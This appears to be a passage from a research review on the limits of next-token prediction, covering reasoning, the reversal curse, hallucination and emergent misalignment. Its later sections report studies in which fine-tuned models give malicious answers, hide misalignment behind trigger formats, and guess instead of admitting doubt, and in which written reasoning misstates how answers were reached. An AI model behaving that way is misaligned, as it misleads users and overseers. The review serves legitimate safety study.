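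Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, studied small open models and only a few intentions. Most of the messages came from templates, although the results were similar for 23 messages that Kwon wrote individually. *SimpleToM* (2024), which Kwon cites, found a related gap between inferring what is in someone's mind when asked and applying that inference without being asked. That makes a gap of this kind more plausible but doesn't confirm Kwon's account of what happens inside the models.

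The gap may come from post-training rather than from learning on text. Kwon measured replies only in models that developers had post-trained to be helpful assistants. A model that has learned that suggestions are usually welcome may offer them even when its activations contain the information that this sender only wants someone to admire the birdhouse. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that post-training improves explanations of what speakers intend, because a model can get better at explaining what a speaker wants without becoming more likely to act on it.

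Kwon points out that a kind reader might reasonably add a gentle suggestion, so not every offer of feedback is a mistake. A model could also ask what the sender wants. When Kwon told Qwen2.5-3B in the prompt what the sender wanted, 93% of its replies honoured the wish for recognition. Telling it only to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the proportion from 65% to 45%, because the model offered help even more often.

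## Whether models learn to reason or only the written record of reasoning

Ana infers an offer of tea from a hot kettle through a short chain of reasoning that neither she nor Ben puts into words. Textbooks, papers and forum answers leave gaps too, since they mostly contain conclusions and tidy explanations without the failed attempts that came before them. A model that learns to predict such text might learn what a finished argument looks like but not how to find one. Predicting one token at a time might also encourage shortcuts that work on the training text but fail elsewhere.

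### What a written solution leaves out

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* that these gaps matter most for hard problems. A textbook solution to a school algebra exercise shows roughly the steps anyone would take, so a model can learn the method by predicting the solution. They contrast this with the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which a line turns clockwise about one point in a finite set until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. The solver must work out whether the line can start so that it uses every point as a pivot infinitely often.

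The line can keep returning to every point if it starts with about half of the points on each side. It keeps this balance as it turns, and in any given direction essentially only one line divides the points this way, so it must keep coming back to each of them. The proof takes a few sentences and no advanced mathematics, but only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard techniques that didn't work, while the successful ones experimented with the geometry. The published solution leaves out both the failed attempts and the experiments. The reason for its first step becomes clear only later, so whoever wrote it already knew how the proof would end.

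Xiang and colleagues write the process as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a)

where q is the question, the z's are thoughts that nobody recorded, the s's are the written steps and a is the answer. The training text contains q, the s's and a. A model has to get from q to s₁ without the thoughts that led a person there.

In principle, a good enough predictor could work out the missing thoughts internally, as Andreas suggests models do with an author's beliefs. But a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. Xiang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude for the value of (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π. The expression simplifies to 1, but neither model ever got it right when it had to answer immediately. Models do much better on such questions when they write out the steps, because each step lets them do more computation before answering.

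Another remedy is to put the missing thoughts into the training text. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, had GPT-4o-mini insert background knowledge and reasoning into mathematical web pages. They then continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the expanded pages, still by next-token prediction. It solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, compared with 5.7% after training on the same amount of the original text and 19.4% after training on step-by-step paraphrases of the pages. Some of the improvement may come from GPT-4o-mini's greater mathematical skill. However, a model that began with a little outside help also improved over three rounds of training on thoughts it had written itself. These results suggest that much of the difficulty lies in how little of their reasoning people write down, and that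 next-token prediction can teach more reasoning when the text contains more of it.

### A path that is easy to find backwards

The order of the text can also cause trouble, even when nothing is missing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrated this with a path-finding task. A centre node has d arms, and the goal is at the end of one of them. With two arms, the graph might be:

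12 → 58 → 21 → 9

12 → 40 → 3 → 77

The model receives the six connections in random order, followed by the start (12) and the goal (9). It has to write the path from start to goal, which is 12, 58, 21, 9. This is easy to work out backwards, because only one connection leads to 9, from 21, and only one leads to 21, from 58.

As usual in next-token training, the model's input at each step includes the correct earlier nodes. When it predicts 21, the input already includes 58, so it only needs to look up the connection that starts there and can ignore the goal. Only the choice between 58 and 40 requires planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's involuntary cues.

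The cheat also makes the decisive first step harder to learn. A model that was starting to trace paths backwards could benefit from feedback on every node along the way. But once the lookup predicts the later nodes perfectly, they add nothing to the loss, and the model can learn only from the first step. That step takes a series of operations, and one wrong operation makes the result no better than a guess. With ten candidates for each of four operations, the model would have 10,000 combinations to search and no sign that it was getting closer.

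Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks (a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture) on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. On graphs with five arms, the networks found the right path 19.1%, 19.4% and 20.2% of the time, about what choosing an arm at random would give. With two arms, they were right about half the time. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The models had practised this task extensively, unlike the rare ciphers in *Embers of Autoregression*.

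Two changes to training fixed the problem, at least in part. In one, the networks learned to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal, and all three scored over 99% with five arms. In the other, dummy tokens replaced the correct earlier nodes, so the networks had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large scored 99.0% with five arms, but the two networks without pretraining scored 0%, and even GPT-2 Large failed when the arms were much longer. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this second method did not work consistently. Training only on the first step didn't help, with an accuracy of 18.9%. So the model needs information from the later nodes, and the cheat prevents it from using that information.

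The failure therefore comes from putting the hardest decision first and then revealing it while the model learns everything after it. Neither the information in the text nor next-token prediction as such is at fault, because the reversed path contains the same nodes and the networks that learned it used the same loss. This isn't quite learning misalignment as defined earlier, because the objective does reward planning. If there are too many graphs to memorise, the model with the lowest loss is one that plans, but training fails to find it.

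The failure in the path task also differs from the common complaint that errors build up as a model writes. If each token had a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 200 tokens would contain an error 87% of the time. A program could reduce that problem by checking the text and going back to fix mistakes. In the path task, the model has never learned which arm to choose, so there is no good plan for such a program to recover.

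Researchers have since found other training methods that work. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), transformers that also learned to predict their own next internal state solved close to 100% of the graphs in every shape tested. In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), Noci, Bachmann and colleagues had models run several steps ahead internally before choosing a token, which substantially improved their results on mazes and Sudoku. Both methods still train models on a fixed text, which supports the conclusion that how developers apply the objective matters.

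It is less clear how much ordinary text resembles the path task. The windmill proof does, since it starts with the step that is hardest to find. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that novels do too, because an author has to plan a plot twist before writing the chapters that set it up. But they haven't shown that ordinary text causes the same failure, and they didn't test very large models. A model that could write notes before answering could trace the path backwards in them, then copy it out in the right order.

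### Facts learned in one direction

People make some simple inferences almost without noticing. Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often can't make this kind of inference. The researchers fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on made-up facts about fictional people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, with the name and description always in the same order.

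When the description came before the name in training, GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it could supply the description from the name 50.0% of the time, but never the name from the description (0.0%). In that case, given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Adding facts about other people in both orders, to show that such sentences can be reversed, made no difference.

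Tests on real facts gave some evidence of the same problem. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parents it had named, it could identify their famous children only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son. GPT-4's post-training may have made it less likely to reveal personal information, but Llama-1 base models also did much better in one direction than the other.

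The training objective may explain why this happens. A model trained on the sentence about Barrington learns to predict the description after the name, but the sentence doesn't require it to do the reverse. This is learning misalignment in the sense used here, because users need the model to recall facts in both directions and the objective trains only one.

The reversal curse is a failure to learn a fact in a usable form, rather than a general inability to reverse one. A model can easily reverse a sentence that is in its prompt. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this distinction with a controlled experiment, which found that the failure was caused by word order and not by a misunderstanding of inverse relations. Training on facts in both orders largely removed it. However, *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues,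 2024) argues that even trillions of tokens of ordinary text will not solve the problem, because so many facts are rare. Also training models on reversed text had some success.

The training objective matters here too. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that Gemma-3 4B still scored near 0% after ordinary next-token training. They then trained a version of the model on each fact with a part missing, followed by the complete sentence. Accuracy on facts about invented celebrities rose to 45.0%, but it was 0% when the part the model later had to supply was never the part removed in training.

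Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the model's activations for each fact and its reverse. These were no easier to match than those for unrelated facts, at least with a simple classifier. The model seems to have stored the reverse as a separate fact without learning that the two sentences express the same one.

However, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) reports that fine-tuned models can sometimes reverse facts that belong to a larger structure of knowledge. Models also shouldn't reverse every statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B". For example, if Ben is a plumber, it doesn't follow that the plumber someone mentions is Ben.

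### Sentence patterns as a shortcut

A model can also give the right answer without using the meaning of the question. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Where is Paris located?" A model that has seen many questions of this form about countries might associate the form itself with countries. When the researchers asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", one model still answered "France."

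To test this, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 statements of fact. Each type of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. A place, for example, "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country, while statements about genre followed a different pattern. The researchers then changed the words or rewrote a fact in another type's pattern. The table shows the share of correct answers from the instruction-tuned models.

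| Wording of the prompt | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Same pattern, words with opposite meanings | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Same pattern, random words | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Same meaning, different pattern | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Another type's pattern | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Reversing the meaning hardly affected the answers, but using another type's pattern roughly halved the accuracy. The base versions behaved similarly. MIT's news article about the study, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* (Zewe), reports that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense. This is true of questions with reversed meanings, but the models mostly failed on those with random words, so the Paris example makes the effect look stronger than it usually was.

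The design also made models unusually likely to use the shortcut. Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the statements vague, so "a fundamental association" doesn't indicate whether the answer should be a country or something else. Apart from the subject's name, the main clue was the form of the sentence. The experiment shows that models will rely on such a clue when it is reliable in the training text, but in ordinary text the words usually make clear what kind of answer is needed.

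Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models they hadn't fine-tuned. GPT-4o judged whether messages were positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.69 when reworded prompts followed familiar patterns and 0.36 when they followed unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.44, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 0.33. But the researchers counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it had not. Some drop was likely because a model that fails with one wording will often fail with a synonym too. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they don't know what those models were trained on. They did not test reasoning models.

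### What reinforcement learning adds

Leading systems have become much better at solving unfamiliar problems with a single correct answer. Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, have risen substantially since its launch. A system that had learned only the appearance of reasoning should do badly on such problems.

The improvement is evidence that language models can learn to solve difficult problems, but they may not have learned this by predicting text, because developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In the path task, a model trained this way would have to choose the first step itself, and it would receive no reward for following the wrong arm to its end. High scores alone can't show how much this later training contributed.

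OpenAI's o1 wrote differently from models without this training. Xiang and colleagues cite results on olympiad-style problems in which other models wrote solutions about as long as people's, as we would expect if the models had learned to reproduce finished solutions. The o1 models were the exception, and their advantage generally grew as the problems got harder.

To find out what the base models could already do, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, let models attempt each problem many times. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is

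1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. After reinforcement learning, its chance is 60% on one and zero on the other. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 30% of the problems on average and the base model 2%. With 128 attempts at each, the base model solves about 92% on average and the trained model 50%, because it never solves the second problem.

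Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models with up to 32 billion parameters. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions that had gone straight into reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. The results were similar for programming, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by guessing.

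Luck doesn't explain most of the base models' successes. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning on problems that the models got right less than 5% of the time in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. On harder problems, it sometimes wrote long solutions in which it reconsidered its own steps. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning made these models better at finding reasoning they could already produce, but didn't teach them new kinds.

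This counts against the idea that pretraining teaches only the appearance of reasoning. It is weaker evidence about what people's writing teaches, because a recent base model's training text may include worked solutions by other models. The conclusion also depends on how many attempts it is reasonable to allow. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution to any problem. If training turned a one-in-a-million success into a reliable one, most users would say the model had learned something new.

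Reinforcement learning could also go further than it did in these experiments. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that a model trained with the standard method can't learn from a problem it never solves, because there is no successful attempt to reward. The paper argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this limit.

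Yue and colleagues found that a model can acquire new kinds of reasoning through distillation, in which it trains on solutions written by a stronger model. Distillation usually relies on next-token prediction, but the solutions show many more of the intermediate steps than a textbook does. The result fits with Ruan and colleagues' experiment, in which models learned more from predicting web pages when the missing thoughts were added.

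### Whether written reasoning shows how a model got its answer

Models that reason at length write out plans, doubts and corrections before they answer, with phrases such as "Wait". Neither text prediction nor reinforcement learning on checkable problems requires this text to be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Text prediction rewards a model for writing the way people write. Reinforcement learning gives the same reward for a correct final answer whether or not the model accurately describes how it got there.

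Some correct answers do follow faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues also checked difficult problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model trained by reinforcement learning had solved six that it rarely got right, but its attempts included correct reasoning for only four of them. On the other two, it must have reached the answer by luck or in some way the written steps did not show. A model can also reason correctly and still answer wrongly, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 was true and then answered that it was incorrect.

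Valid reasoning can also mislead readers about which steps mattered. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) divides models' reasoning into sentences, compares how people interpret it with how the models use it, and finds that people's interpretations are often wrong.

The path task is a simple example of the difference. When GPT-2 Large had to predict the whole path at once, it learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it was working backwards. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found more direct evidence of backward reasoning inside transformers trained to predict two tokens at a time. Yet such a model writes the path from the centre to the goal (12, 58, 21, 9), as if it had worked it out in that order.

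## Unreliable behaviour and how much of it comes from text-only training

People blame text prediction for several kinds of unreliable behaviour, including written reasoning that misdescribes how a model got its answer. The cause could also be the developers' choice of training text, the further training they add, or user input that nobody planned for.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) traces such behaviour to misspecification, a gap between what a system's designer intended and what they implemented. The gap can be in the data. Web text contains biases and factual errors that the designer didn't want the model to learn, and it increasingly contains the output of earlier models, which could reinforce their mistakes. The gap can also be in the training process. For example, if a system's score depends on whether its predictions come true, and people act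 on those predictions, it may learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Finally, the designer may not have specified what the system should do under distributional shift, when inputs differ from its training data.

Learning misalignment, as defined earlier, covers both the data and the training process, because together they determine what a model is rewarded for learning. Distributional shift is a separate problem, because a model can learn exactly what training rewards and still behave badly in situations where training didn't reward any particular behaviour.

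Kenton and colleagues were writing when GPT-3, a base model, was the leading example of a language model. To separate the effects of text prediction from those of later training, we can ask three questions about each failure:

- Would a perfect predictor of human text show it? If so, better prediction will not remove it.
- Does the base model show it? If it does and a perfect predictor would not, the model has learned its training text imperfectly.
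- Does post-training reduce it or increase it?

### False statements

Some falsehoods are common in the training text. If 60% of the people who answer a question online get it wrong, a perfect predictor of their answers will also be wrong 60% of the time. TruthfulQA consists of questions like this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that base models can repeat errors in their training text, and that post-training reduces some of these, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

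Models also produce plausible falsehoods that nobody wrote, usually called hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They argue that pretraining would lead to errors like this even if the training text contained no mistakes.

Their argument compares generating true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random picks from all the plausible false ones. A language model can take this test without any extra training. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

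error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of possible true statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model generates statements it would accept and how often such statements occur in the training text.

Suppose a model wrongly accepts 5% of the false statements and wrongly rejects 15% of the true ones, so its error rate on the test is 10%. The model gives each false statement it accepts a probability above 1/|E|, so these statements make up at least 5% of what it generates. The true statements it rejects make up 15% of the training text. If δ is zero, statements it would reject must also make up 15% of what it generates. Nearly all of that 15% must be false, because there are few true statements and the model gives each one it rejects a probability of at most 1/|E|. Together with the 5% from false statements it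 accepts, this means at least about 20% of what it generates is false.

For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small too, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling some of its probabilities.

A birthday doesn't follow from anything else about a person, so a model that has never seen the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear exactly once in the training text. This estimate uses a method devised by Alan Turing. If one in five birthdays in a large sample belongs to someone the sample mentions only once, about one in five further birthdays would belong to someone the sample doesn't mention.

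The figure of 20% holds only for very large training sets. The full theorem subtracts several corrections, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million.

A perfect predictor of error-free text would make no such errors, because it would give the correct date for every birthday. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make none either, but it would predict text badly, since people who write about a birthday usually know the date. Kalai and Santosh Vempala made an earlier version of this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A base model's uncertainty may show only in its probabilities. If it gives all 365 dates the same probability, the program that generates the text still picks one, and the resulting sentence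 contains no sign of doubt.

The proof applies to any model that learns to match the frequencies in a limited sample, even if the model doesn't use next-token prediction or train on text. This kind of hallucination therefore isn't specifically a result of learning from text alone.

Other false statements don't come from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to tokens, since the model receives pieces such as "EEP" instead of separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained on reasoning, reliably counts correctly by spelling the word out.

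Post-training could also teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, and several methods do reduce hallucinations. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. One answers "I don't know" to the remaining 30, while the other guesses and gets three of them right. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, the first model scores 70 and the second scores 73, despite giving 27 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gives partial credit at most.

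They suggest telling models to answer only if they are more than a certain amount confident, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. When t is 0.75, the penalty for a mistake is 3 points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which doesn't match its formula.) The cautious model still scores 70, but the guesser's score falls to 73 − 81 = −8.

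This is a good explanation of why a developer who wants high scores might end up with a model that guesses. But Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much test scores have influenced any model's training. Their closest evidence is an OpenAI graph of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

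The reward also affects whether an invented date counts as deception. Kenton and colleagues call a false signal deceptive only if the listener's response benefits the system, for example by giving it a higher reward, and they do not require an intention to deceive. On this definition, a base model's invented birthday is just an error, but the same sentence is deceptive if a human rater believes it and rewards the reply for it.

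### Answering instead of asking

Someone who isn't sure what another person means can ask. When a student of English said she was the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor", her teacher replied, "Oh, like a head girl?" At the same point in the conversation, ChatGPT-3.5 congratulated her on her big responsibility.

The example comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), which studies how people and models establish common ground. The study used 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person was supporting, teaching or trying to persuade another. For each of that person's messages, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote an alternative based on the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then identified three kinds of message: requests for clarification, follow-up questions that ask for more information, and acknowledgements such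 as "I see".

| Kind of message | Setting | People | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Emotional support | 3.05% | 0% |
| Clarification | Teaching | 3.77% | 0.57% |
| Clarification | Persuasion | 0.28% | 0% |
| Follow-up question | Emotional support | 27.87% | 10.78% |
| Follow-up question | Teaching | 12.04% | 11.56% |
| Follow-up question | Persuasion | 8.18% | 1.66% |
| Acknowledgement | Emotional support | 12.9% | 1.05% |
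| Acknowledgement | Teaching | 16.59% | 5.68% |
| Acknowledgement | Persuasion | 6.11% | 1.8% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that model-written messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to do any of these things. The figures for acknowledgement probably exaggerate the difference, because a message counted as acknowledgement only if it did nothing else. ChatGPT-3.5 tends to write long replies, so one that began "I can understand why that would make you feel down" and then gave advice would not count.

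A perfect predictor would not have this problem, because given the same conversations it would ask for clarification as often as people do and at similar points. Shaikh and colleagues appear to have tested only models with some post-training, so it is unknown whether base models have the problem. Base models might also ask too rarely, because they have seen relatively little everyday conversation.

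To test the effect of post-training, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and tested it at ten points during instruction tuning and ten during preference tuning. They measured how well the model agreed with people about when to use each kind of message, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Instruction tuning had no clear effect, but agreement fell steadily during preference tuning, with correlations of −0.70 to −0.89 with the amount of training. It fell from 18.5 to 15.3 for follow-up questions, from 26.9 to 19.3 for acknowledgements and from 12.4 to 9.8 for clarification.

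The rate at which the model asked for clarification rose from 0.47% to 0.93% after preference tuning, though both figures are too uncertain to show much. Preference tuning seems mainly to have made the timing of these requests worse.

The preference data may explain part of this. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the replies marked as better and 18.35% of those marked as worse. A question usually helps only after the other person answers it, so a judge who compares single replies may prefer the one that answers immediately. The tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise have the same bias, because they give no credit for asking what the user meant.

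Telling a model to ask more questions did not solve the problem. When instructed to do so, ChatGPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional support messages, well above the rate for people. It also began asking for clarification, in 1.2% of messages, but its timing was slightly worse than chance. These models date from 2023, and current systems may ask at very different rates.

### Continuing the apparent author

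A text predictor can also give bad answers because the text so far looks like it was written by someone who would give them. Codex, which was trained only by next-token prediction, is the clearest case. It continued faulty code with more faulty code, as a perfect predictor would.

Kenton and colleagues describe an experiment in which someone asked GPT-3 a nonsense question, "Which colorless green ideas sleep furiously?" The model answered that they were "the ideas of a sleep furiously". Kenton and colleagues treat this reply as an example of distributional shift, in which the question was too unlike the training text for GPT-3 to handle. Andreas's account would suggest that the model inferred an author who writes nonsense, but that seems to fit less well. Most people who got this question would say that it made no sense, or make a joke, and a perfect predictor would probably do the same,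 at least if the earlier questions and answers were sensible.

Another experiment they cite is consistent with both explanations. When the prompt included examples of sensible replies to nonsense questions, GPT-3 responded appropriately to this question and some others, but still gave nonsense answers to many more. The examples could have changed who seemed to be writing, or just shown the model how to handle an unfamiliar kind of question.

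Post-training probably reduces this kind of failure, because it trains the model to write as one helpful author whatever the user writes. It doesn't eliminate the failure, since in Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations the latest user message could still move a post-trained model away from its default assistant persona.

### Emergent misalignment

Later training can also produce bad behaviour that nobody was trying to teach. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. It praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

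The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original researchers had selected because the results were interesting, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

In the original study, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that these models still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the flawed code without such a purpose. Stating the purpose therefore didn't stop models from learning to write insecure code, but it greatly reduced how far that behaviour spread.

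Some misalignment had spread anyway. Dubiński and colleagues put ordinary questions inside a message that resembled the training requests, in which the user said they were preparing class materials and wanted the answer "for legitimate purposes only". GPT-4.1, which had shown almost no misalignment on the plain questions, gave misaligned answers to these 7.1% of the time, while GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

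One explanation is that the flawed code changes which kind of author the model writes as. Suppose 1% of programmers are saboteurs who hide a flaw in half of their replies, and the rest leave one by mistake in 5% of theirs. After three flawed replies in a row, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the author is a saboteur, who might well give malicious advice on other subjects too. If the user had asked for flawed code to use in a class, both kinds of programmer would supply it, so the flaws would not be evidence of which kind wrote the replies. This explanation fits the original comparison well, but it fits the 7.1% figure less well, because a request for class materials gives no more reason to suspect the author during the test than it did during training.

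Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, looked for such a change inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that researchers can try to interpret, and trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models.

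In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice. Because the models' own training data are secret, they searched a million public web documents for text that activated these features, and found stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the features come from what people write. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did cause it. Wang and colleagues also had mixed results with human-written data, so the effect may depend on the form of the training examples as well as their content.

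In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of a persona. They measured how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and data. Changing the format of the training data but not the content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, weakened the effect by 52.5% on average. When they instead used a prompt to tell a model to be evil, distance made no difference.

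Their results are good evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, because such a switch should affect all prompts alike. They reported each correlation for the layer of the network where it was strongest, though it held across many layers. But distance only predicts where the bad behaviour will appear, and doesn't explain why training on insecure code should lead to praise for Nazis and not just to more bad code. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a persona that appears only in certain contexts, which would fit both sets of findings.

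The effect could also come from damage to earlier safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes. Schreiber and Goldstein's results give this some support, since models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. However, Wang and colleagues found about as much emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training, so such damage can't be the whole explanation.

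Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to excessive training. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two training runs each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs, and three more did in one run. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code. Model size may matter only for code, since Vetter and colleagues produced misalignment with bad advice in models of 7 to 27 billion parameters.

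Two of the three models affected in only one run were base models, so the effect doesn't require earlier post-training, though it does require the fine-tuning itself. Changing the pretraining text has not prevented it. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different pretraining text all became misaligned after such fine-tuning, including models that had behaved much better beforehand. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of undesirable examples in the pretraining data of small artificial models, which had little effect on how widely misalignment spread from an easy task. Pretraining may supply the material for a malicious persona, but these studies give no sign that a particular mix of text determines whether fine-tuning will bring it out.

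More training can also suppress the misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples removed it completely on their test questions. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *An Emergent Mirage* that such quick recoveries largely disappeared after they controlled for response length. The misalignment may also be hidden. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when it was asked to format its answer like code.

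### Which failures come from predicting text

| Failure | Would a perfect predictor of human text show it? | Does the base model show it? | What does post-training do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating common errors | Yes | Yes | Reduces some of them |
| Inventing facts | No, if the text is accurate | Yes | Can reduce it, but tests that reward guessing work against this |
| Answering instead of asking | No | Unknown | Preference tuning made the timing of questions worse |
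| Continuing flawed code | Yes | Yes | Probably reduces it |
| Answering nonsense with nonsense | Probably not | Yes, in GPT-3 | Probably reduces it |
| Emergent misalignment | No, on ordinary questions | Only after harmful fine-tuning, and not reliably | Can cause, suppress or hide it |

Repeated errors and flawed code are the clearest cases of misalignment learned from text prediction, because a model that predicted text better would still show both. Invented facts also begin in pretraining, but they result from learning from a limited sample, and a model also trained on images would have the same problem. The best evidence suggests that emergent misalignment and the failure to ask for clarification come from later training.

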